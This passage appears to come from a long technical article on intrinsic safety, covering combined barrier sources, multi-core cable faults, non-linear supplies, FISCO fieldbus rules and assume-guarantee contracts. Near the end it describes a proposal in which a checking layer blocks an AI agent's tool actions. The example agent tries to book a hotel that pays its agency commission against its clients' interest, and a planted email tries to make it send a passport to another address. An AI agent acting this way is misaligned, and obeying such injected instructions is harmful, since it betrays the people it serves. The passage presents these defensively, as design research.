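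Neither reading tests the rule for coils and capacitors, because PTB's circuits contained no deliberate inductance. By July 2019 the proposal had also narrowed to resistance and capacitance, the only properties covered by IECEx's *Draft ExTAG Decision Sheet ExTAG/522C/CD Spark Assessment* (2019), which TestSafe prepared.

### Two sources in one loop

Some loops have more than one source. For example, one barrier might power the transmitter while a second, wired to the same two conductors, powers a display. Each barrier passes all five comparisons with the transmitter, but those comparisons do not cover both barriers feeding the same fault.

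Sources in series add their voltages, and sources in parallel add their currents. The results for two of the 28 V, 300 Ω barriers are:

| Quantity | One barrier | Two in parallel | Two in series |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest voltage | 28 V | 28 V | 56 V |
| Highest current | 93 mA | 186 mA | 93 mA |
| Highest power | 0.65 W | 1.3 W | 1.3 W |
| Current permitted for IIC, with the factor of 1.5 | 120 mA | 120 mA | Less than 45 mA |

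The parallel pair delivers 186 milliamps, which exceeds both the 120 milliamps that the table permits for hydrogen at 28 V and the 180 permitted without a safety factor. A break in the wiring could therefore ignite hydrogen, even with no cable or transmitter attached.

Checking the transmitter's current limit would not reveal this problem. Its Ii is 200 mA, so 186 mA passes, but Ii is set to protect the inside of the transmitter, not to prevent ignition of the gas around the wires, as the table is. This transmitter would fail on power, because the pair can deliver 1.3 W and its Pi is 0.9 W. But a similar model with a Pi of 1.5 W would pass on voltage, current and power, and the loop would be just as dangerous.

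The integrator doesn't need to check the table for a single barrier, because the certifier has already done so, but a new combination of sources is a new source that no certifier has examined. Two 28 V barriers in parallel would meet the limit for hydrogen only if each delivered at most 60 milliamps, which requires at least 467 Ω in each. The original pair would pass with group IIB gases, since the table permits 448 milliamps without the safety factor and about 299 with it.

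The integrator also has to work out Co and Lo again for the parallel pair. The pair still delivers 28 V, so Co stays the same, but doubling the current divides Lo by four. For IIC, Lo would fall from 4.1 to about 1.0 millihenries. The 1% threshold for inductance falls with Lo, so a coil that was below it with one barrier may exceed it with two and trigger the 50% rule.

### Two ways to calculate the combination

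The installation standard and Part 25 have slightly different methods for linear sources. Pepperl+Fuchs compares them for a source of 10 V and 10 milliamps connected to one of 20 V and 20 milliamps, each with a resistance of 1,000 Ω:

| Connection | Installation standard, IEC 60079-14 | Part 25, Annex B |
|---|---|---|
| Series | 30 V, 20 mA, 150 mW | 30 V, 15 mA, 112.5 mW |
| Parallel | 20 V, 30 mA, 150 mW | 15 V, 30 mA, 112.5 mW |

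The installation standard's method adds one quantity and takes the larger value of the other. This overstates what the pair can deliver. In the parallel case, even the sum of the two sources' separate maximum powers is only 125 milliwatts. Part 25 solves the actual circuit. In series, for instance, 30 V drives current through both resistances, giving 30/2,000 = 15 milliamps. Its formula for the parallel voltage is

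Uo = (U1 × R2 + U2 × R1)/(R1 + R2) = (10 × 1,000 + 20 × 1,000)/2,000 = 15 V.

Pepperl+Fuchs calls Part 25's approach more realistic, but the 15 V applies only while both sources remain connected. If the wire from the 10 V source comes loose, the other source charges the cable to 20 V. An integrator who had read Co from the table at 15 V would then have permitted too much capacitance, so using 20 V is safer.

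Often the designer never intended to connect the sources and does not know how a fault might connect them. The integrator then checks the series and parallel cases separately. For two of the hydrogen loop's barriers, these are 56 V with 93 milliamps in series and 28 V with 186 milliamps in parallel. The integrator need not assume 56 V and 186 milliamps together, because two sources cannot be in series and in parallel at the same time.

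The earthing may rule out one of the cases. If two barriers both deliver +28 V relative to the same earth, joining their output wires puts them in parallel, and no contact between their wires can add their voltages. If one delivers +28 V and the other −28 V, the voltage between their wires is 56 V. Isolators have no fixed connection to earth, so their outputs could join in series or in parallel.

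According to Pepperl+Fuchs, a combination of sources assessed by these calculations can reach level of protection ib at best, even if every source is certified as ia. It therefore cannot be used where explosive gas is present continuously or for long periods, because those places require ia.

### Circuits that share a cable

Damage to a cable can join sources that the designer kept apart. Suppose two copies of the original 300 m hydrogen loop, each with valid documents showing that it passes, run through one cable, and something crushes the cable so that their conductors touch. The barriers are now in parallel and can deliver 186 milliamps. The stored energy also increases, because the loops' combined capacitance is 144 nanofarads, 72 from each, against a Co of 83.

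The 2010 edition of Part 25 added requirements for assessing faults in multi-core cables. The number of possible contacts between circuits grows quickly. Ten circuits in one cable make 45 pairs, and faults can also join three or more circuits. Under the 2019 draft of Part 25, the integrator can avoid most of this work by using an individually screened (Type A) cable or a fixed and protected (Type B) cable, because each circuit in these cables keeps its own level of protection and gas group. For a Type C cable, the integrator has to work out the level of protection and gas group of the combined circuits.

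In a Type A cable, anything that would push the conductors of two circuits together is likely to hit a screen first. This protection is built into the cable, whereas Type B protection depends on how the cable is installed. The same cable could be Type B when clipped inside a steel duct and Type C when trailing across a floor, so rerouting the cable later could invalidate the assessment even if the conductors are untouched.

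The two hydrogen loops could share a Type A or Type B cable without further calculation. In a Type C cable, they would exceed the IIC limits if they came into contact. They could pass with weaker sources and less cable. With 467 Ω in each barrier and 147 m of cable in each loop, the connected loops would have a current of at most 120 milliamps and a capacitance of about 83 nanofarads. Using separate cables, or a cable with individual screens, would usually be easier.

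For level ic, the draft requires the integrator to consider faults in the field wiring only if the cable is Type C, so the choice of cable alone can determine whether a loop needs a fault analysis.

### Sources limited by electronics

Every source so far has been linear, with a resistor to limit its current. Some isolators and power supplies use transistors instead. These can hold the full voltage until the current reaches a set limit, which makes the graph of voltage against current a rectangle. The voltage of a trapezoidal source, which is between these two types, stays level at first and then falls in a straight line.

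The table compares three sources with a Uo of 28 V and an Io of 93 mA. The trapezoidal one is a 42 V supply with a 450 Ω series resistor and diodes on the field side that limit the output to 28 V.

| Current drawn | Linear source | Trapezoidal source | Rectangular source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 mA | 28 V | 28 V | 28 V |
| 31 mA | 18.7 V | 28 V | 28 V |
| 47 mA | 14 V | 21 V | 28 V |
| 70 mA | 7 V | 10.5 V | 28 V |
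| 93 mA | 0 V | 0 V | Up to 28 V |
| Highest power | 0.65 W | 0.98 W | 2.6 W |

The electronic source is both attractive and dangerous because it holds its full voltage up to its current limit. At 20 milliamps, this rectangular source gives a transmitter the full 28 V, whereas the barrier, a linear source, gives only 22 V. But a spark is also a load, and it needs voltage and current at the same moment. A spark with 14 V across it could draw 0.65 W from the linear source and 1.3 W from the rectangular one.

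Uo and Io give only the two ends of the line on the graph, not its shape in between. According to the 2006 text, some non-linear circuits may safely deliver only one-fifth of the current that the curves predict. At 28 V in hydrogen, that would reduce the limit from 120 mA to 24 mA. A rectangular source of 28 V and 93 mA would look safe in the table but could be at nearly four times its real limit.

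IECEx guidance therefore calls for spark tests on non-linear supplies. A short circuit is the worst case for a simple barrier, but a supply that holds its voltage constant up to a current limit is different. According to the 2006 text, its worst case is usually a series resistor that draws the most current the supply can give without its voltage dropping. This is the corner of the rectangle on the graph, where the supply delivers its greatest power.

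If a laboratory has tested a non-linear source and listed Co and Lo on its certificate, the integrator can use that source alone in a loop much as before. But the integrator cannot calculate a missing limit from Uo and Io. Nor can the integrator assume that the 50% rule covers a coil and a capacitor together, because the 2006 text gives that rule for linear circuits only. The certificate has to list the combinations the laboratory accepted.

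Pepperl+Fuchs treats a source as linear if its Po equals a quarter of Uo × Io. The 28 V barrier meets this condition because both values are 0.65 W. The trapezoidal source in the table, with a Po of 0.98 W, does not meet it.

### The graphical method of Annex C

The simple formulas cannot handle a non-linear source joined to another source, because the voltage-current curve of the combination may have a shape unlike that of either part. Annex C of Part 25 provides a graphical method, which Pepperl+Fuchs identifies with a PTB report, ThEx-10. The method starts with a graph of voltage against current for each source. The integrator combines the graphs by adding the currents at each voltage for sources in parallel, or the voltages at each current for sources in series.

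In one example, a linear source of 20 V and 400 Ω is in parallel with a rectangular source of 12 V and 40 mA. The rectangular source is assumed to absorb no current when the linear source holds the wires above 12 V.

| Voltage on the wires | Linear source | Rectangular source | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 V | 0 mA | 0 mA | 0 mA |
| 16 V | 10 mA | 0 mA | 10 mA |
| 12 V | 20 mA | 0 to 40 mA | 20 to 60 mA |
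| 6 V | 35 mA | 40 mA | 75 mA |
| 0 V | 50 mA | 40 mA | 90 mA |

The combined graph slopes down from 20 V to 12 V, runs level from 20 to 60 milliamps, then slopes down again to 90 milliamps. An integrator who added the published limits would get both ends of the graph right, but would miss the dangerous part in the middle if they treated the pair as one linear source of 20 V and 90 milliamps. They would expect 36 milliamps at 12 V, where the pair can deliver 60, and a maximum power of 0.45 W, when the real maximum is 0.72 W.

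Next, the integrator chooses one of the annex's diagrams. Groups IIC and IIB have separate sets, and the choice within each set depends on the loop's inductance, including the cable's. Each diagram has limit curves for sources of any shape. The integrator draws the combined graph on the diagram, checks that it stays within the limits, and uses the curves to find the permitted capacitance. Because each diagram corresponds to a particular inductance, this capacitance is permitted in a loop that also contains that inductance. The integrator then verifies the result against Part 11, as the annex directs.

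If the designer does not know how the sources might connect, the integrator has to draw and check a separate graph for each possibility. An additional source or a longer cable may change the graph or the choice of diagram, so the work has to start again.

Annex C of Part 25 is informative, which means it is guidance and not a requirement. Annex B, which gives formulas for linear sources, has also been informative since the third edition. In either case, the integrator must still justify the combination in the system document.

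The method also needs information that the five comparisons do not use. Annex C lists the parameters needed to describe each source's output, and Uo, Io and Po may not be enough. For example, to draw the trapezoidal source in the earlier table correctly, the integrator must know about the 42 V supply and the 450 Ω resistor behind its terminals. If the certificate does not give the shape of the output, the integrator has to get it from the manufacturer or ask a laboratory to test the combination.

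## Predefined systems that replace the calculation

A fieldbus, a digital network in which many instruments share one pair of wires for power and data, combines several of these difficulties. Each instrument adds capacitance and inductance, the cable may be a kilometre long, and the demand for current favours non-linear sources. For such networks, the standards specify a whole type of system in advance, and the integrator checks that each part belongs to that type instead of comparing the parts' limits with each other. Part 25 has a clause on these predefined systems and annexes for two of them, FISCO for fieldbus and 2-WISE for two-wire Ethernet.

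### Too little current for a shared cable

Suppose a plant has ten pressure transmitters. In ordinary loops, each one needs its own barrier and pair of wires. On a fieldbus, all ten could connect to one main cable, the trunk, through short branches called spurs. A terminator at each end of the trunk, made from a resistor and a capacitor, stops signals from reflecting. The cable and devices between the two terminators form a segment. The signalling standard allows up to 32 devices on a segment, and each needs at least 9 V.

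A linear supply runs out of current long before it reaches 32 devices. Fieldbus Foundation's *FOUNDATION Fieldbus Application Guide* (2004) gives an example with a Uo of 22 V and an Io of 214 milliamps. In normal operation this supply provides 19 V through 123.4 Ω. Since the devices need 9 V, only 10 V can drop across the resistance, and the most they can draw is

(19 − 9)/123.4 = 0.081 A, or 81 milliamps.

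That is enough for four devices at 20 milliamps each. A 400 m trunk at 44 Ω per kilometre adds 17.6 Ω of resistance, which cuts the current to 71 milliamps and the number of devices to three. The 214 milliamps on the certificate would flow only into a short circuit.

A lower-voltage supply may have a higher Io, but this does not help, because less of its voltage is left above the 9 V minimum. Another supply in the guide has an Io of 248 milliamps but normally provides 12.8 V through 78.5 Ω, so its devices could draw only 48 milliamps. Other estimates for entity-rated supplies are similar. Pepperl+Fuchs gives 70 milliamps as typical, and Instrumentation Tools' forum post *Intrinsically Safe Fieldbus* gives 80 milliamps and four devices at best.

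Fieldbus Foundation simplified part of the entity comparison. It recommended that makers certify every device for at least 24 V, 250 mA and 1.2 W, and every supply for no more than those values. Any supply and device that follow the recommendation pass the voltage, current and power comparisons. The integrator still has to add up the capacitance and inductance of all the devices and the cable, and the recommendation does not increase the current.

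### The FISCO limits

FISCO, the Fieldbus Intrinsically Safe Concept, deals with both problems. According to Control Global's *FISCO is Fortified Intrinsic Safety* (2010), manufacturers asked PTB to develop it. The IEC published the results as a technical specification in 2002 and as a full standard in 2005. It has since withdrawn that standard and moved its rules for apparatus to Part 11 and its rules for complete systems to Part 25.

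| Part of the segment | FISCO limits |
|---|---|
| Supply | Uo from 14 to 17.5 V; Io no more than 380 mA; Po no more than 5.32 W |
| Each field device | Ui at least 17.5 V; Ii at least 380 mA; Pi at least 5.32 W |
| Capacitance and inductance of each device | Ci no more than 5 nF; Li no more than 10 µH |
| Cable resistance, both wires | 15 to 150 Ω/km |
| Cable inductance | 0.4 to 1 mH/km |
| Cable capacitance | 45 to 200 nF/km |
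| Total cable length, including spurs | 1,000 m for group IIC; 5,000 m for group IIB |
| Each spur | No more than 60 m |
| Terminators | One at each end of the trunk; 90 to 100 Ω, with no more than 2.2 µF |
| Number of field devices | No more than 32 |

These are the values in Pepperl+Fuchs' guide. The Fieldbus Foundation's older guide has a spur limit of 30 m and a minimum cable capacitance of 80 nanofarads per kilometre, with a warning that both might change. It also limits IIB segments to 1,900 m, for signalling reasons rather than to prevent ignition.

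No FISCO supply may exceed 17.5 V, 380 milliamps or 5.32 W, and every FISCO device must accept these values, so any pair passes the first three comparisons. The supply must also meet Part 11's ignition limits for its gas group, which may allow less than 380 milliamps.

A linear source of 17.5 V and 380 mA could deliver only 1.7 W, so the power limit is high enough to allow non-linear supplies. Fieldbus Foundation allows linear and trapezoidal outputs at level ia, and rectangular ones at ib. A laboratory assesses the supply once, by spark testing if necessary, and the integrator can then use it without drawing the graphs in Annex C.

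A segment may have only one power source. All other devices take power from the cable and never feed any into it, even when they transmit. A fieldbus device can transmit this way because it signals by varying the current it draws. Pepperl+Fuchs describes a device that draws 10 milliamps on average and varies this by 9 milliamps up or down, so the current ranges from 1 to 19 milliamps and never reverses.

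An instrument with its own battery or mains supply may join the segment if insulation separates that supply from the fieldbus terminals. Fieldbus Foundation allows no more than 50 microamps to leak from the instrument into the cable. According to Control Global, a plant cannot back up the power on a FISCO segment with two supplies that share the load.

### The PTB ignition tests

For FISCO, PTB ran ignition tests on a power supply together with its fieldbus cable and connected devices, using trunks and spurs with a range of cable characteristics. With one active supply, the capacitance and inductance in the cable and devices did not make the system less safe. The integrator can therefore leave them out of the calculation if every part stays within the FISCO limits.

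This result also allows more current. As Pepperl+Fuchs explains, a designer can set the supply's limits from the ignition curve for resistive circuits instead of the stricter one for inductive circuits. The difference can be large. For a linear supply with an Io of 250 milliamps, the calculation used for the hydrogen loop gives

Lo = 2 × 0.000040/0.375² = 0.00057 H, or 0.57 millihenries.

A kilometre of FISCO cable can have an inductance of 1 millihenry. It would fail the ordinary comparison with Lo, but FISCO permits it.

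The physical reason is probably that the stored energy is spread along the cable. Pepperl+Fuchs notes that the entity method treats the cable as one coil and one capacitor, whereas FISCO treats its inductance and capacitance as distributed. The resistance of the wires slows the discharge from the far end, as in any long cable.

Fieldbus Foundation, Control Global and Pepperl+Fuchs all report the same conclusion, but none gives the number of trials or how close the circuits came to ignition. Their accounts are good evidence of what PTB concluded but do not show how much margin FISCO has. Automazione Plus' *Building blocks* (2009) adds that the results supported ten devices for group IIC and more than twenty for IIB. The present limit of 32 devices comes from operating requirements, and most supplies run out of current well before reaching it.

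FISCO sets lower as well as upper limits on cable parameters because it relies on tests of a particular kind of network. A cable with 40 nanofarads per kilometre stores less energy at a given voltage than one with 200, and would be the better choice in an ordinary loop. In a FISCO segment it is outside the permitted range, so the integrator cannot rely on FISCO to show that the segment is safe. This does not make the cable dangerous. The lower limit was reduced from 80 to 45 nanofarads per kilometre, which suggests that the original figure did not mark the start of a hazard.

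### One segment checked by both methods

Fieldbus Foundation works through an example of an entity segment with four field devices, a terminator and 400 m of cable. The supply has a Uo of 22 V, an Io of 214 mA and a Po of 1.19 W.

| Item | Voltage, current and power it accepts | Capacitance | Inductance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminator | 30 V, 300 mA, 1.2 W | 0 nF | 0 µH |
| Pressure transmitter | 25 V, 300 mA, 1.2 W | 2 nF | 10 µH |
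| Level probe | 24 V, 350 mA, 1.6 W | 5 nF | 10 µH |
| Temperature transmitter | 24 V, 300 mA, 1.2 W | 5 nF | 20 µH |
| Solenoid valve | 25 V, 250 mA, 1.2 W | 3 nF | 10 µH |
| Cable, 400 m | Not applicable | 41 nF | 248 µH |
| Total | | 56 nF | 298 µH |
| Permitted by the supply | | 165 nF | 350 µH |

The integrator compares three values for each of the five items, which makes 15 comparisons, and then checks the two totals. The segment passes all 17 checks, and the guide calls it intrinsically safe.

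However, the guide's calculation does not apply the 50% rule. The guide dates from 2004, before the installation standard set out that rule clearly. The devices contain 15 nanofarads and 50 microhenries, both far above 1% of what the supply permits. Unless the certificate allows both limits in full, the permitted inductance falls to 175 microhenries and the segment fails. The longest cable would then be about 200 m. A longer cable might be justified because the cable's ratio of inductance to resistance is only 13 microhenries per ohm, against a permitted 31, but the integrator would still have to account for the devices' inductance.

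Under FISCO, the integrator confirms that the supply, terminators and devices carry the FISCO mark, that the cable is within the permitted ranges and that no length exceeds its limit. These checks replace the 15 comparisons and the two totals. In one of the guide's examples, an 820 m trunk has spurs of 10, 2 and 5 m, so the total length is 837 m, below the limit of 1,000 m for group IIC.

The integrator may have to calculate the cable's capacitance if the data sheet gives separate values for the wires and the screen. The cable in the entity example has 56.4 nanofarads per kilometre between its wires and 91.8 between a wire and the screen. If the circuit is isolated from the screen, the integrator adds half the second value to the first, which gives 102.3. If the screen connects to one side of the supply, the integrator adds the full second value, which gives 148.2. Both are within the FISCO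 range.

The integrator must also check that the segment will work. In another example in the guide, a FISCO supply for group IIC provides at least 12.4 V and 120 milliamps to six devices at the end of a 400 m trunk. Each device draws 15 milliamps. If one spur shorts, its junction box limits that spur to 40 milliamps, so the total current is 5 × 15 + 40 = 115 milliamps. At that current, the trunk drops 2.0 V and the junction box drops 0.1 V, which leaves 10.3 V for the devices.

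The two methods compare as follows for a 400 m trunk in group IIC, using the guide's example supplies:

| | Entity method | FISCO |
|---|---|---|
| Current available to the devices | 71 mA | 120 mA |
| Number of 15 mA devices | 4 | 8, or 6 with an allowance for a shorted spur |
| Voltage, current and power | Three comparisons for each item | FISCO mark on each item |
| Capacitance and inductance | Two totals, perhaps with halved limits | Cable within the ranges; lengths within the limits |
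| Replacing a device | Repeat the comparisons and totals | Check the new device's mark and ratings |

Both methods also require the integrator to check the gas group, level of protection, temperature class and air temperature. According to Pepperl+Fuchs, a FISCO supply of about 100 milliamps usually powers four to eight devices. Gas group IIB allows more devices. One supply in the Fieldbus Foundation's guide provides 265 milliamps, enough for ten devices at 20 milliamps each, with room for two more.

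FISCO also shortens the written record. According to PROCESS Worldwide's *PROFIBUS — Simple and Safe in Explosion Hazard Zones*, the list of components is itself the proof of intrinsic safety if every component is FISCO-certified. An ABB manual reproduced in ManualsLib's *FISCO (Fieldbus Intrinsically Safe Concept)* also allows a plant to add devices, or replace them with another maker's, without a new calculation, as long as every device is FISCO-certified. The replacement transmitter that pushed the 340 m hydrogen loop over its limit could not have been FISCO-certified, because its Ci was 22 nanofarads.

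### The high-power trunk

For many plants, eight devices on a segment were still too few. Pepperl+Fuchs says this led to the high-power trunk, which it now calls the industry standard. The trunk relies on increased safety, a construction method that prevents sparks and hot surfaces, and is not intrinsically safe. Control Global gives typical supplies of 24 to 28 V and 350 to 500 mA.

Boxes called field barriers, mounted along the trunk, limit the energy that enters each spur. The spurs can follow FISCO, so a technician can still connect or remove an instrument while gas may be present. Before opening the trunk, a technician normally has to switch it off or make sure that there is no gas. Plants that use this design keep FISCO for the instrument connections, where technicians work most often, but give it up on the trunk to supply more power.

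### 2-WISE and two-wire Ethernet

2-WISE (2-Wire Intrinsically Safe Ethernet) applies the same approach to a faster network. It provides the intrinsic safety rules for preventing ignition in Ethernet-APL, a form of Ethernet for process plants that can carry data and power over two wires.

The edition of Part 25 that incorporates Amendment 1 of September 2025 covers 2-WISE in Annex H. The annex has separate requirements for powered systems, in which the cable carries both data and direct current for a device, and communication-only systems, in which the cable carries only data. The annex also covers the wiring and the descriptive system document.

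Annex G (FISCO) and Annex H (2-WISE) are both normative, so a system must meet the requirements of the relevant annex to count as FISCO or 2-WISE. For a 2-WISE system, an integrator should take the port and cable limits from Annex H and not assume that the FISCO values apply, since a FISCO mark does not show that a device meets the 2-WISE requirements.

### Parts outside the profile

A profile is a set of limits that every part must meet. It saves work because each maker checks its product against the profile once, and the product can then join any conforming system. But every device has to withstand the strongest supply the profile allows. The hydrogen loop's transmitter accepts 30 V, but only 200 milliamps and 0.9 W, and its Ci is 12 nanofarads. It fails the FISCO limits on current, power and capacitance, and would fail even if the supply on its segment could deliver no more than 0.8 W.

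The integrator also can no longer trade one quantity for another. In the hydrogen loop, a transmitter with less capacitance allowed a longer cable. But a FISCO segment for group IIC is limited to 1,000 m of cable whether its devices have 5 nanofarads each or none. A segment of 1,010 m needs a separate assessment, however small its other values are.

Some parts without a FISCO mark can still be used. Simple apparatus may join a segment if each item has no more than 5 nanofarads and 10 microhenries. At levels ia and ib, the integrator must also consider how hot each item could get when supplied with up to 5.32 W. For devices certified before the 2002 specification, Fieldbus Foundation requires the integrator to compare the individual limits, even if they are labeled as suitable for FISCO. The rules are looser at level ic, where, according to Pepperl+Fuchs, a device without FISCO certification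 may join if its Ui is at least 17.5 V, its Ci is no more than 5 nanofarads and its Li is no more than 20 microhenries.

Fieldbus Foundation also allows a plant to connect entity-rated devices to a FISCO supply if the integrator takes special precautions to show that their limits are compatible. But the mixed segment is no longer a FISCO system, so the integrator again has to add up the capacitance and inductance of the cable and devices. The supply's certificate may not give the limits needed for this calculation, because FISCO does not require a Co or an Lo. If it doesn't, the integrator needs a supply that also has entity ratings, a certified converter for the spur to the entity-rated device, or an assessment of the whole segment.

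## Contracts for software and AI components

The loop check is a special case of a method that engineers use for many kinds of components. For each component, they write an assume-guarantee contract (a "contract" for short) that states what the component needs from its surroundings and what it does in return. They then work out what the contracts imply together.

*A Model for Probabilistic Reasoning on Assume/Guarantee Contracts* (Delahaye and Caillaud, 2008) traces the need for such methods to changes in the aerospace and car industries. Companies that had designed everything themselves began buying whole subsystems from suppliers, and more design errors went unnoticed until the subsystems were put together.

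### What a contract states

A contract is a pair (A, G). A behaviour is one complete history of everything that matters, such as every voltage and current in a loop over time. The assumption A is the set of behaviours in which the surroundings do what the component needs. The guarantee G is the set in which the component does what its maker promises. A component M, treated as the set of behaviours it allows, satisfies the contract if each of them that lies in A also lies in G:

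M ∩ A ⊆ G

The component may do anything outside A, so adding every behaviour outside A to G does not change which components satisfy the contract. Theorists do this to keep the later formulas short. *Contract-Based Decomposition of Temporal Logic Specifications for Networked Systems under Arbitrary Partitions* (2026) calls the result the saturated form.

Two saturated contracts, (A1, G1) and (A2, G2), combine into one contract for the pair:

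- **Guarantee:** G1 ∩ G2
- **Assumption:** (A1 ∩ A2) ∪ ¬(G1 ∩ G2)

The symbol ∩ means "in both sets", ∪ means "in at least one" and ¬ means "not in". The combined guarantee is that both promises hold.

The combined assumption is the union of two sets. The first, A1 ∩ A2, contains the behaviours that meet both components' assumptions. On its own, it would make the integrator responsible for every assumption, including those that one component already meets for the other. The second, ¬(G1 ∩ G2), removes that unnecessary responsibility by adding every behaviour that would break a guarantee. Components that satisfy their contracts never produce such behaviour together, so the integrator does not have to prevent it.

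Delahaye and Caillaud prove that if two components each satisfy their own contract, the pair satisfies the combined contract. The same formula works for any finite number of components.

### The hydrogen loop as contracts

Suppose the barrier has a Um of 253 V, and consider only voltage. The barrier's contract assumes at most 253 V on the ordinary side and guarantees at most 28 V on the field wires. The transmitter's contract assumes at most 30 V on the field wires and guarantees that the transmitter will not ignite the gas and will add at most 12 nanofarads of capacitance.

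| Ordinary side | Field wires | Within the combined assumption? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 230 V | 24 V | Yes | Both assumptions hold |
| 230 V | 35 V | Yes | A barrier that satisfies its contract never allows this |
| 400 V | 35 V | No | Neither certificate covers this, so the plant has to prevent it |

The combined assumption holds as long as the ordinary side stays at or below 253 V. It no longer includes the transmitter's requirement of 30 V or less, because the barrier meets it. It includes only conditions on the plant, such as keeping within Um.

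With a 32 V barrier, the field wires could reach 31 V without breaking any guarantee. That voltage would violate the transmitter's assumption, so the plant would have to prevent it some other way. A failed comparison therefore identifies an assumption that nothing in the loop guarantees.

*A Generic Model of Contracts for Embedded Systems* (2007) allows one component to have several contracts. The barrier's second contract guarantees that no spark in the field wiring will ignite hydrogen if the wiring's capacitance is no more than 83 nanofarads. The transmitter and cable together have 72 nanofarads, so they meet that assumption.

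The theory also covers a task that integrators already do by arithmetic. *Pacti* (2023) describes an operation called the quotient, which derives the contract for a missing part from the contract wanted for the system and the contracts of the parts already chosen. In the hydrogen loop, it would give the cable's limit of 71 nanofarads.

The other task is checking whether a new component can replace an old one. It can if its contract refines the old one's, meaning that it assumes no more and guarantees no less. A new transmitter that accepts the same voltage, current and power but has a Ci of 2 nanofarads meets this condition, so the plant can install it without repeating the calculation. The earlier replacement model does not meet it because its Ci is 22 nanofarads.

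The formula also handles circular dependence correctly, as in the earlier hypothetical pair that could settle at 32 V and 100 nanofarads. Both assumptions fail in that state, so neither component breaks its guarantee. The formula therefore leaves the state outside the combined assumption, and the integrator still has to rule it out.

Contracts can also describe behaviour that can't be expressed as a single number. *A Contract Theory for Layered Control Architectures* (Mazo, Compton and colleagues, 2024) uses them to divide a robot vehicle's controller into layers. The top layer chooses which regions to visit, the middle layer plans a path and the bottom layer drives the motors. If each layer satisfies its contract, the vehicle meets requirements such as returning to base repeatedly and never entering a dangerous region.

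### Guarantees that hold only with some probability

An AI model rarely comes with a guarantee that holds every time. Delahaye and Caillaud extend contracts to components that meet their guarantees with a stated probability, given a known distribution for some of their inputs. If two components meet their guarantees with probabilities of at least β1 and β2, the pair meets both with a probability of at least β1 × β2. For components at 99%, this lower bound is about 98% for two and about 90% for ten.

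The multiplication is valid only if the components' random inputs are separate and neither component controls the other's. This condition is hard to meet in an AI system. Suppose a safety filter catches 99% of the harmful text in a test set, and an integrator uses it to check a model's output. The model produces the filter's input, so the test set's distribution no longer applies. Under Delahaye and Caillaud's rules, the designer can no longer treat that input as random, so the filter's guarantee has to hold for any text the model produces.

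### Parts assessed before anyone knows the system

Safety engineers already reuse parts whose important property is behaviour. A different kind of contract can show whether the pressure transmitter reads the pressure correctly, which entity parameters do not. In an example from *Analysing Ultra-Wide Band Positioning for Geofencing in a Safety Assurance Context* (2022), the maker of a pressure sensor knows that it performs less well at very low temperatures, so the sensor's safety contract includes a temperature condition. The evidence comes from tests and records of the sensor in use, and the integrator judges whether the promised performance is enough for the system.

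In ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, a safety element out of context is a part developed without a particular vehicle in mind. A chip maker, for example, may develop a microcontroller before any carmaker has chosen it for a braking system. The chip maker documents its assumptions about the chip's safety requirements and the features of the rest of the vehicle. The carmaker then checks those assumptions against the real design. If one is wrong, somebody has to change the chip or the vehicle, or show that the difference does not matter.

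Some of these checks resemble the loop check. Suppose the chip detects an internal fault within 10 milliseconds, the rest of the system needs 30 milliseconds to respond, and the brakes must reach a safe state within 50. Detection and response take at most 40 milliseconds in total, so the design passes.

Other assumptions are stated in words, and each supplier chooses which to write down. Barrier and transmitter makers use the same short list of limits, but a carmaker could confirm every assumption in a chip's documents and still miss one the supplier never considered. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) recommends using an assurance case, a structured argument backed by evidence, to explain how a supplier found its assumptions and why the list is complete. A reviewer can then ask whether the supplier considered how the manufacturer would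 integrate the component, and whether the manufacturer considered where people would use the finished system.

### Modular assurance from contracts

An assurance case for a large system can become too complicated to maintain. In *Modular Assurance of Complex Systems Using Contract-Based Design Principles*, McGeorge and Glomsrud (2024) propose dividing the case according to the system's contracts. Both work for DNV, a Norwegian company that assesses ships and industrial equipment.

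The method uses two kinds of module. A component module contains the argument that one component keeps its guarantee if its assumptions hold. A refinement module contains the argument that a guarantee or assumption elsewhere in the system is enough to meet a particular assumption. The example system has three components and needs four component modules, including one for the system itself, and four refinement modules.

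In the hydrogen loop, the certificates correspond to component modules and the five comparisons correspond to refinement modules. A comparison such as "28 is less than 30" is a complete refinement argument, whereas the same step for a ship's navigation software might need simulations and the judgement of several specialists.

The method saves work in a similar way to entity approval. If a supplier changes a component, the integrator can keep every module whose assumptions and claims are unaffected. McGeorge and Glomsrud see a large advantage for product lines, in which a few components form many combinations. They illustrate the method with an abstract example and do not measure how much work it saves.

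They leave experts to supply the arguments inside both kinds of module and to verify that the contracts are complete. The theory can show that every listed assumption is met, but it cannot discover an interaction that nobody listed. The integrator therefore still has four things to prove:

| What the integrator must show | Hydrogen loop | Component valued for its behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Something meets every assumption | Five comparisons and the certificates' conditions | An argument for each assumption |
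| The guarantees together meet the system's requirement | The standards have already established this for ignition | A separate argument for each system |
| The contracts cover every interaction that matters | Rules on insulation, earthing and cables | Expert analysis of the complete design |
| The delivered part is the one assessed | Part numbers and factory audits | Version records and controls on updates |

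### Proof-Carrying Contracts

Two proposals from October 2026 apply contracts to AI. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) deals with AI agents, programs in which a model uses tools to send messages, make payments or book services. Its method puts an interface called the Airlock between the agent and its tools. The agent may request any action, but each request must include a mathematical proof that the action will keep to an agreed contract. The Airlock checks the proof and runs the action only if the proof is valid.

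In the main example, a family hires a travel agency's agent to book three nights and obtain a visa. The contract limits spending to 2,000 euros, allows the agent to send the passport only to the consulate, and requires each hotel to have a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10. The agent first tries to book a hotel that pays the agency commission. The hotel has no rating, so no valid proof exists and the booking fails. An AI model that both sides chose in advance then rates the hotel 5, so the agent still cannot book it. Later, the agent receives a malicious email with instructions to send the passport to another address, and the Airlock rejects that request too, without needing to detect the agent's motive or recognise the email as an attack.

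The Airlock's role is similar to a barrier's. It limits what the agent can do, so Ciliberto and colleagues do not need to assess the agent's reasoning.

They prove four guarantees, which hold for any agent, including a malicious one:

- The agreed protection holds at every moment from the start of the contract until it closes.
- The Airlock starts a final settlement, such as releasing the agency's fee, only if the agent has achieved the goal.
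- It terminates the contract only if an agreed reason for doing so exists.
- If the contract has a deadline, settlement or termination begins by then.

The last three apply to contracts in the authors' standard form. None of the four promises that the agent will finish its task, since an agent that cannot find a proof cannot act. All of them depend on seven conditions:

| Condition | What must be true | How it could fail |
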